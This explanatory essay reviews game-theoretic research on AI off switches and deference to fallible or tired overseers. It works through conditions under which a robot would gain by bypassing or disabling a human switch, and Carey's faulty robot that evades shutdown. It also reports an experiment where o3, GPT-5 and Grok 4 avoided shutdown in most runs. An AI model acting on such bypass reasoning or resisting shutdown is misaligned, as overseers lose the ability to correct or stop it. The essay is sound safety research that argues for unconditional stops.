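Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, because the person's choice gives it information. If lightning hit the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do well to protect itself. A robot that is certain of the action's value also learns nothing from the person, so it does better to bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

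The game gives the robot no other way to learn about the action. A robot that had one might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needed and decide for itself.

### When the person can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes a fallible person with a single number, p, which is the probability that the person picks the better of two options. Such a person is called "p-rational".

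Call that probability r (earlier, r stood for a cost). Let q be the probability that the action is good, and assume that q is at least one half and that gains and losses both equal 1. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If it defers, the person allows a good action with probability r and mistakenly allows a bad one with probability 1 − r. The expected value is:

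qr − (1 − q)(1 − r) = q + r − 1

Deferring is better by r − q, so the robot defers only if r is greater than q, meaning that the person is right more often than the robot's proposals are good. The robot may therefore not defer even to a person who is right most of the time.

The table shows what happens to 100 proposed actions when q is 0.8.

| | Good actions that go ahead | Bad actions that go ahead | Average value |
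|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Robot defers to an alert person (r = 0.9) | 72 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Robot defers to a tired person (r = 0.75) | 60 | 5 | 0.55 |

The robot defers to the alert person. If a fatigue reading then lowers the robot's estimate of r to 0.75, the robot acts alone, even though the tired person would still stop 15 of the 20 bad actions.

This result depends on the stakes. If the harm from a bad action were three times the benefit of a good one, the robot would defer to anyone with r above about 0.57, so the same fatigue reading would not change its decision.

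Whether the robot should defer also depends on which mistakes a tired person makes. Wängberg and colleagues' full model allows one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. Tired overseers of AI agents mostly seem to approve too much. Deferring to someone who approves everything has the same value as acting alone, 0.60. If that person blocks even 14% of bad actions, about the share of Anthropic's testers who rejected a dangerous command, the value rises to 0.628. This kind of fatigue therefore gives the robot no reason to bypass the person, unless asking itself lowers the value. The robot has a reason to do so only when the person blocks good actions, and a monitor that reduces fatigue to a single number can't distinguish that error from approving bad ones.

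Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues' irrational person deliberately picks the worse option, which is an odd way to model human error. They instead model a person who can't always tell two options apart, perhaps because time is short. In their formula, the person chooses correctly about 98% of the time when the options differ in value by twice the typical noise in their judgement, but only 54% of the time when they differ by a tenth of that noise. Mistakes then fall mostly on choices that matter little. That is a reason to trust a tired person with important choices, although Anthropic's testers mostly missed a command that was plainly dangerous.

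### Both numbers come from the machine

Suppose the robot is overconfident, and the true value of q is 0.5 instead of 0.8. Acting alone is then worth 0, while deferring to the tired person is worth 0.5 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.25. The robot calculates that it gains 0.05 by acting alone rather than deferring, but it actually loses 0.25. The expected-cost rule for handbacks has the same weakness.

A robot that allowed for its own overconfidence would do better. If it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that the true figure was 0.5, it would defer to the tired person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use.

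A deeper problem is that the AI can't estimate r from behaviour alone. If a person turns down 50 proposals in a row, they may dislike the proposals and be judging well, or they may stand to benefit from them and be judging badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any set of preferences fits any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns preferences into choices. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because a person who has the opposite preferences and always acts against them is about as simple to describe.

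A system therefore must assume what counts as a good decision before it can score anyone's judgement. Planted errors provide that assumption, because someone has decided in advance which requests are bad. But an overseer who is more cautious than the designer will reject requests the designer considers fine, and the system will record this as poor judgement.

### When the person knows less than the machine

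A person can reason perfectly and still lack the facts, like a driver who has just looked up from a film. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to such cases. In its main example, an AI assistant has code meant to delete a user's files. The code works properly on only one of two operating systems, an old one and a new one. Only the assistant knows which one that is, and only the user knows which one the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

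| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75, so the assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and the two share the same interests.

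Telling the user which code it has would be better still, because the user could then refuse both bad combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational person.

Giving the user only part of the missing information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the user makes fewer of the decisions. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are in practice, and their model covers only a single decision in which asking carries no penalty.

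### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot works out from the orders what the person wants, and may follow or ignore each one. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of them is correct, an ideal robot gets better results for them than one that always obeys. The worse the person's judgement, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, although the robot also takes longer to learn what they want.

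Milli and colleagues think a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

The robot's model of the person will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a car whose model ignored motion sickness might treat "slow down" as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

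With one method of inferring preferences, the robot chose the same actions no matter how rational it assumed the person was, so a wrong estimate of the person's rationality did no harm. But the proof assumes this rationality stays constant, so it doesn't cover someone who gets tired. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

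### A robot with a faulty goal

An off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests the theory on that case, CIRL being the broader framework behind the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. Both possibilities are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so the −50 counts as +54.

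A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and reduces the average payoff by 2.5. Since the robot can never gain more than 2, it does more harm than good overall, whatever orders the person gives.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects 54 from carrying on and so ignores the instruction to stop. It is still uncertain about what the person values, as it should be under the theory, but it is wrong about something it treats as certain.

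Carey then made the robot stop automatically when told to. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The outcome is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route and the disaster returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, since even a working robot then shuts down instead of doing its job. A reward that exactly makes up for what the robot loses by stopping fails as soon as avoiding the switch brings any benefit.

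Carey argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module intact.

### The case for an unconditional stop

Carey's faulty robot strengthens the earlier case against letting a system resist an override. A machine that is wrong about its goal may also be wrong about the person overseeing it, so the right to stop it shouldn't depend on its estimate of that person. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, draws a similar conclusion from the formal results. It recommends limiting the agent's permissions and using outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation, because nothing inside the agent can guarantee that it will stop.

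An AI can act without asking for approval every time and still let its user stop it at any point. The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, but they are different in practice. A coding agent can run routine commands without approval while its user remains free to interrupt it. The agent's estimate of the user's readiness could then affect how often it asks for approval, but never whether the stop works. The ability to interrupt protects people less when the damage is instant, as with deleted files, so irreversible actions would still need approval first.

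Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give readiness a different role. Under their definition, a system that leaves people in control meets three conditions:

- Obedience. It always shuts down when the person asks.
- Vigilance. It makes sure that the person will ask whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping.
- Caution. Stopping it does no harm on balance, so it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

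If the person isn't paying attention, such a system has to alert or inform them and still obey, rather than treat their inattention as permission to carry on alone. Carey and Everitt contrast this with a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what they ask, yet still shuts down whenever that is best for them. The user gets good results but has no control, and would be worse off if they wanted the chatbot to obey. The definition is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true interests, which aren't available to the machine.

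Other researchers are trying to build acceptance of shutdown into the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to serve people's interests, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts being stopped. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead puts the system's values in strict order of priority and doesn't require uncertainty about what people want.

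Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that refusal is as likely as these researchers fear, because a request to stop is a sign of danger that a system that cares about people should take seriously. The off-switch game partly supports this. When the tired person in the earlier example says stop, the chance that the action is good falls from 80% to 57%. A robot that considers the possible gain and loss equal would still act, but one that thinks the harm could be a third larger than the benefit would stop. Carey's faulty robot is an exception because it mistakes the harm for a benefit.

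Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Thorstad notes that nothing serious was at stake, and that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up with three models. The models had a task to finish and no particular reason to doubt the person's judgement, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a system would treat someone it considered unfit.

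### Who may use the switch

An unconditional stop can let the wrong person stop a system. A confused passenger might halt a car that is driving well, and an attacker might shut down a hospital's system. Carey and Everitt accept that some users will make harmful requests and that designers must limit what those users can control.

Designers can do much of this without estimating anyone's state of mind. They can decide in advance who holds the switch and protect it with a key or a password. The toddler's parents could have a switch that works remotely. A fixed rule like this is easier to inspect than a fatigue score.

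The risk of trusting the person at the switch also depends on what the switch does. The child in Milli and colleagues' example would have gained control of the car, which is far more dangerous than being able to stop it. In the off-switch game, someone who stops every action reduces the robot's value to zero but can't make it do harm. The case for an unconditional right to stop the machine is therefore stronger than the case for an unconditional right to take the controls. The dispute over final authority in vehicles is largely about the latter.

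That reasoning holds only if stopping is safe. The game sets the value of stopping at 0, but switching off an electricity grid or an aircraft's flight controls could be a disaster. Suppose the value of stopping is −0.5 instead. Even if the robot is overconfident and the true value of q is 0.5, deferring to the tired person is worth 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the same as letting the robot act alone. If the value of stopping is below −0.5, the person's control makes things worse on average.
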